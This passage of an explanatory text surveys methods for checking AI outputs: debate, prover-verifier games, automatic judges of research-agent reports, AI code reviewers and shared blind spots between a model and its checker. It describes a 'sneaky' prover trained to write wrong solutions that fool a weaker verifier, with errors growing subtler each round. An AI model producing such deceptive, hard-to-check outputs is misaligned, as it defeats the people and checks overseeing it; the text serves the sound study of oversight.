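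One advantage of a debate over a single critic is that the opponent is rewarded for exposing an invented bug. The debate can still mislead the programmer if the model on the wrong side argues better. If neither model detects the problem with directory names, the whole debate may be about the wording of the error message.

Most debate experiments with human judges have used reading questions from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used to study RLHF. The debaters can read the story but the judge can't, so the debaters argue mainly with quotations that the judge can trust to be genuine. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues trained models to be persuasive debaters without telling them which answers were correct. Summarising this work in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues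 (2024) say the debates helped both people and weaker models judge the answers. McAleese and colleagues add that judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

Wen and colleagues found that better-written arguments made people accept more wrong answers, but their evaluators heard from only one side. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, and the side with the right answer can usually find better quotations.

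Other experiments had different results. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues in which debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. They also cite a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which human judges did better with debates than with *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Consultancy is a low standard to beat, and a programmer deciding whether to use debate would also want to know how it compares with spending the same time on the code.

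The results may not carry over to code. In the reading experiments, the judges lacked information that the debaters had. The clinic's programmer can see the whole function, but it is hard to notice what one line does. A genuine quotation settles many disputes about a story, but quoting the line with `startswith` would not show whether that line is safe.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

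A *prover-verifier game* changes the model that produces the output. Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the *prover*, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the *verifier*, could judge correctly. They hoped this would also make the solutions easier for people to judge. This is the grade-school maths experiment that Leike, one of the researchers, described.

Training took several rounds, each with the same steps:

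1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. It trains on solutions from earlier provers, and the known answers show which are correct.
2. The prover receives new problems and is told to be either *helpful* or *sneaky*. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one should write wrong solutions that convince it.
3. In the next round, a fresh verifier also trains on the latest solutions, including the sneaky ones, so it learns to resist those tricks.

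The prover's reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch of solutions:

- If v is above zero, the reward is +v when the solution fits the role and −v when it doesn't.
- If v is zero or below, the reward is −1.

If a helpful prover writes a correct solution that the verifier scores at v = 0.5, its reward is 0.5. A wrong solution with the same score would get −0.5. But a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average gets −1, which is lower than the reward for the wrong one. This strongly discourages the prover from writing solutions that the verifier can't follow, even if they are correct.

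When OpenAI trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reported that evaluators who were short of time made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. By the end of the prover-verifier game, many more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct than before the game began, and people could judge them about as well as the earlier ones.

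Even so, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They think their experiment may overstate it, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggest letting one model solve the problem however works best and training another to rewrite the solution clearly. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* describes a "translator" model of this kind. The translator must preserve the solver's mistakes as well as its answer. Otherwise people could approve a clear argument that differs from the original, as can happen when an AI system turns a faulty written proof into a valid Lean proof.

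Kirchner and colleagues tested the approach only on maths, but it might also help with code such as the clinic's function. A model trained this way might explain the function's check in two sentences: "Every file in the directory has a path that starts with `/safedir`. So any path that starts with `/safedir` leads to a file in the directory." The second sentence does not follow from the first, and a programmer may notice that more easily in words than in code. The programmer still has to judge each step, and a clear explanation can make a false step look obviously true.

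The sneaky prover shows this danger. Its errors became subtler with each round, and people judged its solutions less accurately, although the team warns that this part of the human study had design flaws. The method also needs known answers during training, so for the clinic's function, developers would first need a reliable way to tell safe programs from unsafe ones.

### Automatic judges of research agents

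All these experiments with human evaluators date from 2024 or earlier and mostly used short outputs. A research agent may search the web for hours and then write a long report with dozens of citations. Developers often have another model judge such work. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these automatic judges notice errors.

The team copied runs and reports by research agents and used an AI editor to plant one fault in each copy. Two people with graduate-level expertise checked that the copy contained the fault and the original did not. This produced 472 pairs, of which 140 had a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report.

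Each judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the highest overall success rate on reasoning, at 45.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest on tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%).

Equal scores counted as failures, so these results are not worse than guessing. Two judges succeeded on none of the reasoning pairs, more likely because they gave both versions the same score than because they always preferred the faulty one. Some faults were also tiny. In one long report, the editor changed "admits" to "admit", and a judge could reasonably give both versions the same score.

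Other small changes were more serious. The editor swapped two citation numbers, so each claim pointed to the wrong source. In a report on crops, it replaced selenate with selenite, a different selenium compound. The table shows how often the best judge for each kind of fault scored the original higher.

| What the judge assessed | Kind of fault | Best judge's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Summarises findings without noticing gaps | 57.5% |
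| Reasoning | Keeps repeating similar searches | 48.3% |
| Reasoning | Leaves out or invents evidence | 38.0% |
| Tool use | Chooses the wrong tool | 90.9% |
| Tool use | Searches for the wrong thing or gets irrelevant results | 59.7% |
| Tool use | Makes claims that the sources don't support | 51.9% |
| Report | Drifts off topic or covers too little | 43.1% |
| Report | Is badly worded | 50.0% |
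| Report | Has missing evidence, false claims or wrong citations | 51.8% |
| Report | Contradicts itself or is badly organised | 65.5% |

The 90.9% is based on only 11 pairs. Still, the judges were generally better at noticing the wrong tool than at noticing that a source did not support a claim. An unsupported claim is usually more dangerous to someone relying on the report, because they can't tell from the report that the claim is unsupported.

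Judges did better when they scored one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports. However, in the test they scored the step or passage that contained the fault. Outside the test, nobody knows where the fault is, so the judge would have to assess every step or passage and would probably raise false alarms. Scoring passages separately also made it harder to notice when a report had drifted off topic.

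The judge did best when it compared both versions directly and reasoned before answering, a method that took more computation. Evaluators can seldom do this in practice, because someone who has a faultless copy of the report doesn't need to judge the faulty one. The results are a good reason not to treat an automatic judge's approval as proof that a report is sound. They don't show that people would do better, because Wang and colleagues did not measure how often people would notice the same faults. They also did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

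### What happens when teams use AI reviewers

Software teams already use AI reviewers widely. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had personally used AI to review code. 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had reduced it, while 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower.

But survey respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who hadn't. Using AI more often was not associated with less difficulty, and neither was seeing AI comments on the changes they reviewed or seeing them more often.

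This correlation doesn't show whether AI review helps, because people with the most code to review have the most reason to use it. Suppose one developer reviews 20 changes a week without AI, at 30 minutes each, which takes 10 hours. Another reviews 60 changes a week and uses AI to cut the time per change to 20 minutes, which takes 20 hours. The second developer will probably report more difficulty, although AI saves her 10 hours a week. The interviews suggest that this happens. One developer had built a review agent because reviews could have filled his whole day. To separate the effect of AI review from the effect of workload, a company could give an AI reviewer to randomly chosen teams and compare them with the rest.

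The developers also reported problems that arose at least half the time. Of those surveyed, 54% found that AI comments had missed important issues, 35% found inaccurate comments, 28% found the feedback difficult or slow to verify, and 46% worried that their own review was insufficient because they had relied on AI. A reviewer could therefore feel faster and still let more errors through, though the survey did not count errors.

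In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests that coding agents had submitted on GitHub and that had received comments but no formal verdict from a reviewer. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. When both had commented, projects merged between 61% and 68%.

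The researchers conclude that AI reviewers can't replace people, but the merge rates are weak evidence for this. Maintainers may comment only on changes that interest them and leave the rest to the automated reviewer, which would then have a low merge rate even if its comments were excellent. A merge also doesn't show that the code was correct.

Chowdhury and colleagues also examined the comments on the 98 unmerged changes that only automated reviewers had seen. In 60.2% of these changes, at most 30% of the comments mentioned something important, such as a crash or a security problem. The team identified important comments mainly by keywords, and some of the automated reviewers were security scanners. They didn't analyse the comments on merged changes this way, so they can't show that unimportant comments led projects to abandon the unmerged ones.

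A study they cite is more informative about usefulness. Developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers, depending on the reviewer. Some of the ignored comments may have been right, but a comment improves the code only if someone acts on it.

### When the helper has the same blind spots

A helper may overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the output. Suppose the model that wrote the clinic's function treats "starts with `/safedir`" as "is in the directory". A critic that makes the same mistake will approve the function, two debaters that make it will argue about something else, and a verifier that makes it will accept the explanation. Planted errors don't reveal this problem well, because the model that wrote the output didn't make them.

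Several results suggest that the risk is real. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the training rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for the verifier to judge reliably. Verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked better. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poorly chosen training settings might also explain the result.

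The Qwen judge in Zhou, Xu and colleagues' study accepted far more wrong solutions from another Qwen model than from a Llama model, but the other Qwen model was also much stronger, so its errors may simply have been subtler. OpenAI's GPT-5 grader for professional work likewise agreed less with people on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models. None of these studies measured how often the model that wrote an output and the model helping to judge it make the same mistake on the same task. Measuring this would require naturally occurring errors from several models, with each model judging its own work and the others'. This matters in practice because, as Chowdhury and colleagues note, AI reviewers often review code written by models from the same provider.

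Shared blind spots matter most when the helper reports no problem. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, c the share of wrong outputs that the critic flags, and b the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

share of unflagged outputs that are wrong = (1 − p)(1 − c) / ((1 − p)(1 − c) + p(1 − b))

In an invented example, 90% of outputs are correct and the critic wrongly flags 20% of those. If it also flags 70% of the wrong outputs, only 4% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, so people have more reason to trust an output that the critic doesn't flag. If the critic shares many blind spots with the model that wrote the outputs and flags only 20% of the wrong ones, then 10% of the unflagged outputs are wrong. That is the same error rate as without the critic, so the lack of a flag is no evidence that an output is correct.

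Defenders of AI help can reply that people can benefit from a critic without trusting it. If the critic reports that the clinic's function would open `/safedir_old/wages.txt`, the programmer can create that file on a test server and run the function. The result doesn't depend on who suggested the test. The test takes a minute, so a false alarm wastes little time, while a correct warning may prevent a leak. A critic that misses half of the kinds of errors the code's author misses can still catch the other half.

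This reply is convincing for errors that someone can test or look up. A reader who learns that source 7 doesn't support a claim can open the source and check. The reply is less convincing for complaints that a research agent gave up too early, or that a long proof has a gap at its hardest step, because confirming them may take almost as much expertise as finding them. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because they expected contractors to struggle with obscure claims about unaltered code.

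The reply also doesn't help with errors that nobody points out. To estimate how many there are, the clinic could have a programmer review a random sample of the functions that the critic approved, without seeing the critic's comments. If the programmer finds few errors in a large sample, the clinic has some reason to rely on the critic's approval of similar functions. It would need a new sample when it changes either model, because the new pair may miss different errors.
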